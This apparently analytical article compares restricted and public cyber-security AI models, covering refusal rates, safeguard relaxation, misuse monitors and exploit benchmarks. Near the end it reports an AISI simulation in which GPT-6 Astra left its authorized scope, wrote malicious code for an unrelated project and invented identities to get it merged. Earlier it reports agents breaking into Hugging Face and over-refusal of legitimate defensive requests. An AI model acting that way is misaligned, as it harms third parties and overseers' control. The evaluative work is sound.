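The August pattern recurred in November with a stronger pair of models. RemoteExploitBench, a new test from OpenAI, asks a model to remotely break into applications with known flaws in a controlled environment. The applications include GitLab, which stores companies' code, and the database PostgreSQL. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language article that checks OpenAI's announcement against the model's system card, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0% with both standard and relaxed safeguards. In the relaxed setting, it refused every task. GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7%, which OpenAI rounds to 95%.

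This is in one way better evidence than the August set, because a model has to break in to score. GPT-6 Cyber's single failure was an exploit it couldn't get to work remotely. One failure at a 94.7% success rate implies only 19 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, but chance can't account for a gap this size between the two models.

A difference in skill can't explain it either, because Astra never tried. Irregular, a security lab that tested both models, found them broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*).

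OpenAI's charts label the relaxed setting "Daybreak Blue", although most Blue customers don't have it. Park found in OpenAI's developer documentation that relaxed refusals on Astra require Red approval, and that "blue" is only the name of the setting in the request. Some Blue customers have the setting through a limited early release, which OpenAI says it is extending to more organizations and to individual researchers. A security team with ordinary Blue approval should therefore check which safeguards apply to Astra before using the "Daybreak Blue" bars to predict its results.

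Other tests from the same launch show that retraining isn't always needed to unlock offensive work. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, Astra scored 0.0% with standard safeguards and 42.4% with relaxed ones. The GPT-6 Cyber variant reached 48.5%, so most of the gain came from relaxing the safeguards.

Astra builds exploits for ExploitGym but refuses all of RemoteExploitBench, more likely because breaking into a running GitLab server looks like a real attack on a company than just because the target is remote. ExploitGym also ends with an attack on a remote target, though a restricted one. OpenAI lists action against a live third-party target, without explicit authorization from a trusted user, among the harms that Astra itself might start. A developer worried about that has good reason to train the model to firmly refuse anything resembling it, whatever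 filters are running.

Anthropic's results with CyScenarioBench are another exception, because blocks fell from every run to none under Red Team Access, which mainly changes the classifiers. The unblocked runs didn't necessarily succeed, and the model may have refused some steps itself. Still, Anthropic seems to rely more on the classifier to limit offensive work, while OpenAI relies more on the model's training. If so, results for Sol or Astra are a poor guide to what an exemption unlocks on Claude.

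### How OpenAI makes a permissive variant

OpenAI's cyber-specific refusals are fairly recent. It began safety training for cyber with GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. In April it made the first permissive variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, which means training the finished model further for a narrower purpose. OpenAI describes the aim as lowering the model's "refusal boundary", the line between requests it answers and requests it refuses.

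OpenAI's launch posts for the first three variants give the starting model and the aims, but not the training data or the detailed method. A developer could train such a variant by collecting security requests that the model refuses, deciding which of them a vetted professional should be able to make, and rewarding the model for answering those while still refusing the rest. How permissive the variant becomes depends largely on which requests the developer allows and how many kinds of request the training covers. Gaps in that coverage could explain why GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused so much.

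OpenAI can turn a filter off for a single account, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI therefore runs the fine-tuned variant as a separate model and controls who can reach it. Because of this separation, an attacker who steals a Blue login gets only Sol without its outside filters, and Sol would still refuse about 98% of requests like those in the August set.

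Since April, OpenAI has gone from training mainly for fewer refusals to training for skill and restraint as well.

| Variant | Starting model | What OpenAI wanted from the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals; analysis of compiled programs without their source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May preview | GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, later update | GPT-5.5 | Better at finding flaws and helping to patch them |
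| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer refusals on higher-risk work; finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | GPT-6 Astra | Stronger exploit work; keeping to the authorized scope, obeying limits on actions and reporting results accurately |

Since the update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, comparing a variant with its starting model no longer isolates the effect of fewer refusals. OpenAI's *daybreak securing the world* presents the updated model as the company's strongest yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason for longer than Sol, which could improve its results on hard tasks.

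The August results give no before-and-after figure for the May preview because they don't include GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it on. That comparison would have been the cleanest test, since OpenAI changed little apart from making the model refuse less.

This matters less for a plain completion rate than for a benchmark score. A model doesn't need more skill to attempt an answer, so most of the jump from 2.0% to 95.0% presumably comes from fewer refusals. On RemoteExploitBench, Astra scored zero because it refused the tasks, but part of GPT-6 Cyber's 94.7% may come from its extra training. Without testing a version of Astra that doesn't refuse them, we can't know whether it would score 80% or 95%.

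GPT-6 Cyber's focus on scope follows a July incident in which, Riley reports, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved. The incident still shows why permissive variants need training on scope. A general model that refuses to attack any live system won't attack the wrong one, but a developer who trains that refusal away needs another way to keep the model to the systems its user has permission to test.

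All of these variants still refuse some requests. For some internal tests of dangerous biology, OpenAI uses what it calls a "helpful-only" version of a model, because it deliberately trained the ordinary version to refuse much of that work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, by contrast, did not complete 5% of the August requests. OpenAI doesn't say whether it wanted the model to refuse those requests or whether the refusals were left over from Sol's training. The difference matters to customers because OpenAI could remove leftover refusals in the next variant but would presumably keep the intended ones.

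### Refusals that vary by account

OpenAI can also adjust GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals without switching models. OpenAI says the stricter setting, for users flagged as potentially high risk, makes the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests.

Developers can build access levels by adding a signal to the text the model reads and training the model to respond to the same request differently depending on the signal. OpenAI uses a similar idea for age. It trains Astra to apply stricter limits on topics such as gore and romantic roleplay when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

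The second factor in the completion formula varies by account when refusals do. A result for Astra under standard safeguards describes an ordinary user and may be too high for a flagged one. This is a particular concern for security professionals without approval, because someone who frequently asks about exploits looks much like an attacker. If OpenAI flags their accounts, they could get more refusals than the general public.

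The same technique could in principle loosen refusals, so that one model served both the public and vetted testers. OpenAI describes using it only to tighten them, which has a good security rationale. An attacker who forges a signal that loosens refusals gets a permissive model, while one who removes a signal that tightens them gets only what the public already has. A developer can avoid the first risk by keeping the permissive behavior in a separate model.

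This makes the ExploitGym result harder to interpret, because when OpenAI relaxed Astra's safeguards and the score rose to 42.4%, the company might have changed the outside filters, the model's own refusal boundary or both. The result is good evidence that a vetted user can get much more out of Astra without a cyber-specific variant, but much weaker evidence that removing classifiers caused the increase.

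### How far the results apply to everyday defense

The August figures cover the hardest requests. OpenAI says it created the evaluation to measure how far GPT-5.6-Cyber reduces refusals. The natural way to build such a set is to collect requests that the general model refuses, and Sol would score near zero on a set built that way however well it handled everything else. OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose the requests, and outsiders can't check because the set is internal. The 2.0% is best read as a figure for work that OpenAI already expected Sol to refuse.

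The 95.0% also includes any answers that don't work, and scoring can miss useful answers too. In the May example, GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit but offered a version scanner, which a defender who only wants to know which servers need a patch might have preferred. A count of completed requests would presumably treat that response as a failure.

A typical defender would want to know the completion rate for everyday work, such as reviewing code, investigating an alert or checking that a patch holds, but OpenAI's May and August posts don't include one. In May, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 with trusted access can handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows". In August, it wrote that its outside filters can block legitimate defensive work, and that removing them helps with incident response, investigations and vulnerability management. Both statements are plausible, but OpenAI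 didn't support either with a measurement. According to Park, the GPT-6 Cyber system card compares completion rates across access settings on authorized security tasks, including exploit development and red teaming.

SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, is closer to a defender's job. It tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do without their source code, which is also the core of malware analysis. Park reports that Astra solved 62.5% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 88.0% with relaxed ones, while GPT-6 Cyber solved 92.8%. Relaxing the general model's safeguards therefore accounted for 84% of the total gain from standard Astra to GPT-6 Cyber, compared with less than 1% on the August set. The scores measure whether a model solved the whole task, so they combine willingness with skill. But they are what one would expect if general models are mostly willing to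 do defensive work and the safeguards around them sometimes interfere.

How much each change helps depends on the mix of everyday and advanced requests. In an invented example, a general model completes 70% of everyday requests with standard safeguards and 95% without the outside filters, and a permissive variant also completes 95%. For advanced requests, the example uses OpenAI's August rates for the same three setups, which were 1.5%, 2.0% and 95.0%.

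| Team | Standard safeguards | Outside filters off | Permissive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive team, 5% of requests advanced | 67% | 90% | 95% |
| Red team, 70% of requests advanced | 22% | 30% | 95% |

Removing the filters gives the defensive team most of what it can gain, while the red team needs the variant. The size of the defensive team's gain depends heavily on the invented 70%. If standard safeguards already let through 90% of everyday requests, the team would go from 86% to 90%, and applying for Blue might hardly be worth the effort.

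The last few points may not justify a permissive variant for the defensive team either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed vulnerability reports than Sol, and a defender who has to persuade another team to fix a flaw may prefer the more detailed report.

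## Benchmarks and real software: whether fewer refusals mean more security work done

A completion rate counts every answer, including an exploit that fails when someone runs it. To see whether a trusted tier gets more security work done, a customer also needs to know how often the attempts succeed:

tasks solved = completion rate × share of attempts that succeed

Loosening a safeguard gives users more permission but leaves the model's skill roughly unchanged, because that skill comes from training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitGym rose from 0.0% to 42.4% when OpenAI relaxed the safeguards, so the model already had the skill and ordinary users lacked permission to use it. More permission won't help with a task the model fails even with every safeguard off.

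Benchmarks usually report only the share of tasks a model solves, which is the share it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the same test, 6 points higher than Astra. The gap could mean that GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled, or that the two are equally skilled and Astra refused one task in eight, which would give Astra a score of about 42.4%.

### How a restricted model can differ from the public one

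Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the simplest pair to compare because they share an underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. Any real difference between their results on the same tasks should therefore come from the safeguards.

That difference can still be large on the risky requests that Fable 5 reroutes to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Moving to Mythos 5 therefore gives a user a stronger model for those requests, though Anthropic hasn't trained anything new.

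OpenAI's Cyber models are retrained variants, so they can differ from the public model in skill as well as in how often they refuse. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber came closest to changing only what the model was permitted to do, since OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

A developer can also limit the public model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it described the model's cyber abilities as less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Project Glasswing. It also said it had experimented with ways to selectively reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. If this training works, removing the classifiers for a vetted user won't restore the lost abilities.

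The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym probably overstates how much Anthropic held Opus 4.7 back. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards* (Munera, 2026), a post for security practitioners, calls this gap intentional. But the previous model, Opus 4.6, had scored 73.8%, so most of the gap was there before Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, which probably explains much of its lead.

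The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is 0.7 points, or about 11 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, and could easily be chance. The selective training may still have kept Opus 4.7 from gaining a few points. Opus 4.7 scored about 11 points higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, and a model that improves that much at programming would normally get better at finding flaws in code too. Anthropic said it "experimented" with this training, which leaves open how well it worked.

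### What the three benchmarks test

CyberGym covers an early step in vulnerability research. The model gets a description of a known flaw and the source code of the affected program, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, but doesn't have to take control of anything. Defenders do this work when they check whether a bug report is real. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview, describes the benchmark as 1,507 tasks from real open-source software, with one attempt at each.

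ExploitGym tests roughly the next step after CyberGym. The model is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It varies which security protections are on to measure how much each one hinders a model.

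ExploitBench uses only V8 flaws, and OpenAI considers it harder than ExploitGym. It leaves more of V8's defenses on, including a sandbox meant to contain the damage when an attacker corrupts memory, and gives the model less information about the flaw. The standard setting allows 300 turns, each a round of acting and reading the result.

All three test whether a model can reproduce or exploit a known flaw, so a high score is only indirect evidence that the model can find new ones.

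### Scores by variant

The June scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The security vendor Penligent compiled OpenAI's published ExploitBench figures in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* and a later post on Astra.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym, June | ExploitGym, later | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
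| Claude Opus 4.7 (public) | 73.1% | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 83.1% | – | – | 74.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (restricted) | 83.8% | – | – | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 (general) | 81.8% | 25.95% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | 85.6% | 39.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | – | – | 30.3% | 73.5%, later 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | – | – | 32.1% | Below Sol at 300 turns |
| GPT-6 Astra (general, relaxed safeguards on ExploitGym) | – | – | 42.4% | 100% |
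| GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | 48.5% | – |

Scores in the two ExploitGym columns can't be compared with each other, because OpenAI moved to a new internal implementation of the benchmark in August. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on the new implementation. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% comes from that implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% on it, despite scoring 39.5% in June. In early results on the original benchmark, GPT-5.5 built working exploits for 120 of the 898 tasks (13%), about half the rate OpenAI later reported for the same model.

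ExploitBench has the same problem on a smaller scale. Sol's score rose from 73.5% in July to 78.5% in the figures Penligent quotes from Astra's launch. That 5-point change is larger than the 4.5-point gap between Sol and Mythos 5 in July, so the July ranking of the two models doesn't mean much.

Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show mixed results for the specialist models. The June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by almost 14 points on ExploitGym but by only 4 on CyberGym. That gap is roughly what one would expect from a variant built for offensive work, since reproducing a flaw, as CyberGym requires, is closer to ordinary debugging, and the general model was already good at it.

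GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests, while Sol with its outside filters off answered 2.0%. Yet GPT-5.6-Cyber scored only 1.8 points higher than Sol on ExploitGym. That is about 16 more exploits out of 898 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. Sol seems to have been willing to do most of these tasks already, presumably because they involve flaws in a test environment rather than a company's live server, so fewer refusals would add little to the score.

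The next general model, Astra, brought a larger gain than the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 12 points higher than Sol and 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November, a team using Astra with relaxed safeguards therefore had a better exploit builder than a team using the specialist model from August, at least for the kinds of exploit that Astra will write.

GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by 6 points on ExploitGym. It also exploited 40.3% of targets to Astra's 32% in a test on web applications whose source code the model couldn't see, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Refusals could explain part of that gap too, since probing a website from outside looks a lot like attacking it.

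OpenAI found that Sol under Daybreak Blue performed best on ExploitBench at 300 turns, ahead of the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber, and used fewer tokens (units of text) per solved task. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Cyber, which tends to reason at greater length, was still working when the 300 turns ran out. A customer who pays by the token might prefer Sol either way.

Sol also scored highest on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The model gets an open-ended instruction to search a codebase with at least one known flaw, and it earns points for severe and actionable findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower score to its shorter reports, so the variant may have been just as good at finding the flaws.

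GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when OpenAI gave both models the current release of an open-source project and asked for the highest-impact exploits they could find. The scores reflected how severe the findings were and how accurately the model judged their severity. OpenAI credits the variant's specialized training for the better result. This test is the closest to professional vulnerability research, but OpenAI ran it on its own models with its own dataset, so the result would be more convincing if an outside lab reproduced it.

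Restricting access to a model isn't good evidence that it is more skilled, either. GPT-5.5 was open to everyone in May and scored within 1.3 points of Mythos Preview on CyberGym. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, also found the two comparable, as Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics used this parity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. The similar scores and findings at least suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic drew the line between public and restricted models in different places.

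### Flaws in real software

Unlike the three benchmarks, research on current software can involve flaws nobody knows about yet. OpenAI has published several results from this kind of research for its Cyber models. They are impressive, but each covers only one model, so a customer choosing a tier can't tell from them whether a less permissive model would have done as well.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The first, a compiler error, lets an attacker read and overwrite memory they shouldn't be able to access. The second escapes the V8 sandbox, and an attacker can chain the two to run code. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which has fixed the first flaw, rated high severity.

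OpenAI reported at Sol's launch that, in tests on Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, the model found bugs and the building blocks of exploits but didn't produce a complete working chain on its own. The V8 chain doesn't clearly show that the variant is better, because the browser has another sandbox around V8, so the chain isn't a complete attack on Chrome, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe the V8 research as an unaided test of the model. Sol is also very good at exploiting V8 flaws, going by ExploitBench. I would guess that Sol under Daybreak Blue could have found at least the first flaw, but I'm less sure it could have produced the chain.

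**Linux.** OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the automated pipeline that produced the largest result. Scout and analyst agents look for flaws in the kernel, and later stages confirm each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in total and built working exploits for 948. Each exploit turns an ordinary user's access to a machine into full control of it.

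Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The remaining 360 are consistent with *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which reported that people were already discussing about a third of the flaws in public. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

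In a July study with the same research software, Sol had produced 166 exploits. The nearly sixfold increase, often the headline figure, compares a general model with a specialist from the next generation and leaves out Astra. On ExploitGym, which includes Linux kernel flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 18 points higher than Sol, and Astra with relaxed safeguards scored 12 points higher. If the Linux work followed the same pattern, Astra with relaxed safeguards would have found and exploited a large share of the 948. With standard safeguards, it would probably have exploited very few, since it scored 0.0% on ExploitGym under those safeguards.

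OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. They also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. Riley reports that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the new flaws, which is better evidence of useful work than any benchmark score.

These two kinds of result probably need different levels of permission. Searching code for flaws is normal defensive work, and Sol could already find bugs in Firefox. Showing that a known bug is worse than its rating often requires building at least part of an exploit, which developers block much more often. A team with defensive-tier access might therefore have found many of the 81 but had trouble with the 30.

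TechSpot reports that about 150 Anthropic partner organizations with Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June. There is no matching count for the same organizations using a public model, so the effect of permission can't be separated from the effects of a strong model, free credits and many people looking for flaws.

### A hardened network with the safeguards off

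The best evidence that general models have the ability comes from AISI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), AISI tested three general OpenAI models, none of them a Cyber variant, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It ran all three with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Unlike many practice networks, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for the attacker to find. Its builders worked out the likely threats and had the security design reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a model had to find its own way in.

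GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

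Sol and the Astra models had the same permission here, so the difference between them is ability. Switching off the safeguards wasn't enough for Sol. This fits OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports that Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Astra is capable enough that its safeguards are what prevent ordinary users from using it as a very capable attacker.

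Astra refused every RemoteExploitBench task even with relaxed safeguards, so its score didn't measure its skill. Since it could break into Zero Energy in AISI's test, it would presumably have solved many of those tasks if it had attempted them. The difference suggests that AISI's access was less restricted than the relaxed setting OpenAI gives customers, or that Astra responded differently to the simulated network than to the benchmark's servers. Approval alone may therefore not be enough for a Daybreak customer to reproduce AISI's result.

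The 23 successes are limited evidence because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The runs were also repeated attempts on one network, so they are good evidence about Zero Energy but weaker evidence about other companies.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, with a wider range of targets. The test, FrontierCyber, is a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6 Cyber doesn't remove this limit. Riley reports that neither it nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set.

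### What the scores leave out of a security team's day

A benchmark task has a known goal and a clear test of success, but a security analyst may start the morning with 200 alerts, most or all of them harmless. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't measure how well a model sorts those alerts, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether a colleague can act on what it writes.

High scores on old flaws may not carry over to new ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Penligent also lists an internal version labelled June–August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol less than 12%. The label suggests that OpenAI built this version from recent flaws. Models may have seen discussions of the older flaws during training, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit. The 39.0% score is more relevant to a team dealing with new vulnerabilities.

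A perfect score also hides differences between models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both reached 100% on Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, but Mythos Preview was much stronger on CyberGym.

Even a real gain in exploit work may save an analyst little time overall. Suppose an analyst spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week proving that flaws are exploitable, and a more permissive model cuts this to 1 hour. The analyst saves 7.5% of the week. The same improvement could save a full-time exploit developer most of the week. OpenAI's advice in June reflected this difference. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports that OpenAI still recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access to most organizations, even though GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher.

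Finding more flaws can also move the bottleneck to the people who fix them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users, and that many open-source maintainers already have more reports to sort through in the same limited time. InternetUA reports that OpenAI had passed 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's developers by the time it announced GPT-6 Cyber. If each finding and its patch took two hours to review, all 948 would take one person most of a working year.

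## Experiments on written permission: system prompts, claims of authorization and limits of scope

A customer can also try to loosen a safeguard by writing that the work is authorized. An operator can put this in the system prompt, and a user can type it into a request, without asking the AI developer first. Operators can also use the system prompt to restrict a permissive model by listing the systems it must leave alone. There is much better evidence that written limits restrain a model than that written permission unlocks one.

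### What an operator can permit

Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on a constitution published in January 2026, which is separate from the classifier rules of the same name. Under this constitution, the model should treat an operator roughly like a manager it trusts, but not unconditionally. Within Anthropic's policies, an operator can change the model's defaults, narrow them, or give users more latitude. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm rises, and they cannot override a few of the rules. One of these forbids helping with cyber operations that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage.

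If a security firm lists the machines its testers may attack, the model should take that list into account when someone asks for an exploit against one of those machines. But the firm shouldn't be able to get ransomware for use on a hospital by adding a line about a contract. For requests between these extremes, the model has to judge how plausible the operator's text is. The constitution calls for more scrutiny of instructions that unlock behavior than of instructions to be more careful, and warns that people can pose as professionals to get past safeguards.

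OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want, within firm limits set by OpenAI. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are supposed to follow OpenAI and the operator over the user. OpenAI tested whether users could override these higher-priority instructions in GPT-6 Astra, and the attempts failed 99.99% of the time. Astra should therefore keep following an operator's ban on touching certain systems even if a user argues against it. The test doesn't show how often Astra acts on an operator's permission to do something it would normally refuse.

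### Why the prompt may not reach the classifier

A developer can train a model to answer a request only when the system prompt describes an authorized test. An operator can then change whether the model refuses by changing the prompt. OpenAI similarly trained Astra to refuse more for flagged accounts.

A misuse classifier may not receive the system prompt. If it does, the developer may have trained it to ignore claims of permission, because attackers can write them too.

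OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity or biology, which a claim of authorization doesn't change. A slower model then assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI uses this monitor to restrict chained exploit development, among other things, for users outside its trusted access program. The exemption depends on membership in the program, so an outsider can't expect to get it by describing a contract in the prompt.

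It is less clear how written permission affects activation classifiers. They screen the model's internal activity, which depends on the system prompt, so a stated permission could raise or lower the score. When one triggers on Astra, OpenAI pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. That check could still block the answer even if a tester's system prompt has led the model to comply.

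### Students who said they were authorized

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied typed claims of authorization using 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer. The conversations came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems while professional testers attack them, so all the requests were for legitimate defense. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

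The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were more common when the student claimed authorization, for example by mentioning the competition or saying they were on the defending team. They were also more common when the request contained any of 11 offensive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload".

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
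| Without a claim | 11.6% |
| With offensive terms | 30.5% |
| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
| With offensive terms and a claim | 50.0% |
| With offensive terms but no claim | 28.7% |

The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

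Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of claims. A claim may confirm that the request is sensitive, so the model examines it more closely. Or the model may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign, because attackers often pose as security researchers when they try a jailbreak.

The main comparison is observational, so it can't establish that claims of authorization caused the refusals. Students chose when to make these claims, and probably did so more often when a request sounded suspicious or a model had already refused. A suspicious-sounding request could therefore have led to both the claim and the refusal.

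Campbell and colleagues tried to address this by having a model rewrite refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some of the refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second try unchanged. The requests that succeeded the first time apparently weren't resubmitted, so this variation could only lower the refusal rate. Resubmitting the refused requests unchanged would have shown how much of the 8-point drop came from removing the claim.

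The groups are also small. The published rates imply that only about 110 to 140 of the 2,390 requests contained a claim of authorization. For the 50.0% figure, the most striking in the study, the rates fit a group of just ten requests, five of which the models refused, so the figure could easily be due to chance.

Another problem is that software labelled an answer a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "potentially harmful". Helpful answers about malware or hardening a server are quite likely to contain "potentially malicious", which may partly explain why those two tasks had the highest refusal rates.

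Three of the researchers checked 200 of the labels by hand. The software agreed with their majority view 80% of the time, and it labelled 50% of these answers as refusals, compared with the researchers' 35%. It labelled only 12.2% of all answers as refusals, so the sample can't be typical and doesn't quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their refusal rates are upper bounds.

The published figures imply that 35 of the 100 sampled answers the software classified as refusals weren't refusals. It also missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If these error rates hold across the whole dataset, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, giving about 294 refusals instead of 291. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may therefore be about right. Comparisons between groups are less certain, because the software may make more mistakes on some kinds of request than on others.

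Claims and offensive terms also explain little about which requests the models refused. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained offensive terms or a claim scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted mostly to how closely the whole request resembled something harmful.

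All of these claims came from users. Campbell and colleagues worry that security agents will also get more refusals, since the agents' system prompts usually describe a defensive role. The researchers can't test this with their data. Developers train models to trust operators more than users, so a statement in the system prompt could just as plausibly reduce refusals.

It's also hard to know how newer models would respond to claims of authorization. If the 2024 models had learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks, more training against jailbreaks could have strengthened that association. OpenAI has done a lot of this training. On a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts designed to beat its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help 59.0% of the time and Astra 91.5%. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests, so it may be better at telling a plausible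 claim from a suspicious one. The student data are reasonable evidence that a typed claim didn't help much in 2024, but weak evidence about its effect today.

### Instructions that hold a model back

Written limits have been tested more convincingly on models from 2026. In the clearest test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity evaluations where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. AISI also turned off the cyber classifiers to see what Astra would attempt without them.

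When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0%. In some of those runs, it wrote malicious code for an unrelated open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. Instructions that more explicitly ruled out internet access reduced out-of-scope runs to 2 of 500, or 0.4%, without retraining or a filter.

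In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated messages, in some cases even though it had recognized them as automated.

OpenAI has found a similar pattern in ordinary coding, where misbehavior often comes from a model assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. An operator who only lists the permitted targets is relying on the model to infer that everything else is forbidden. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real.

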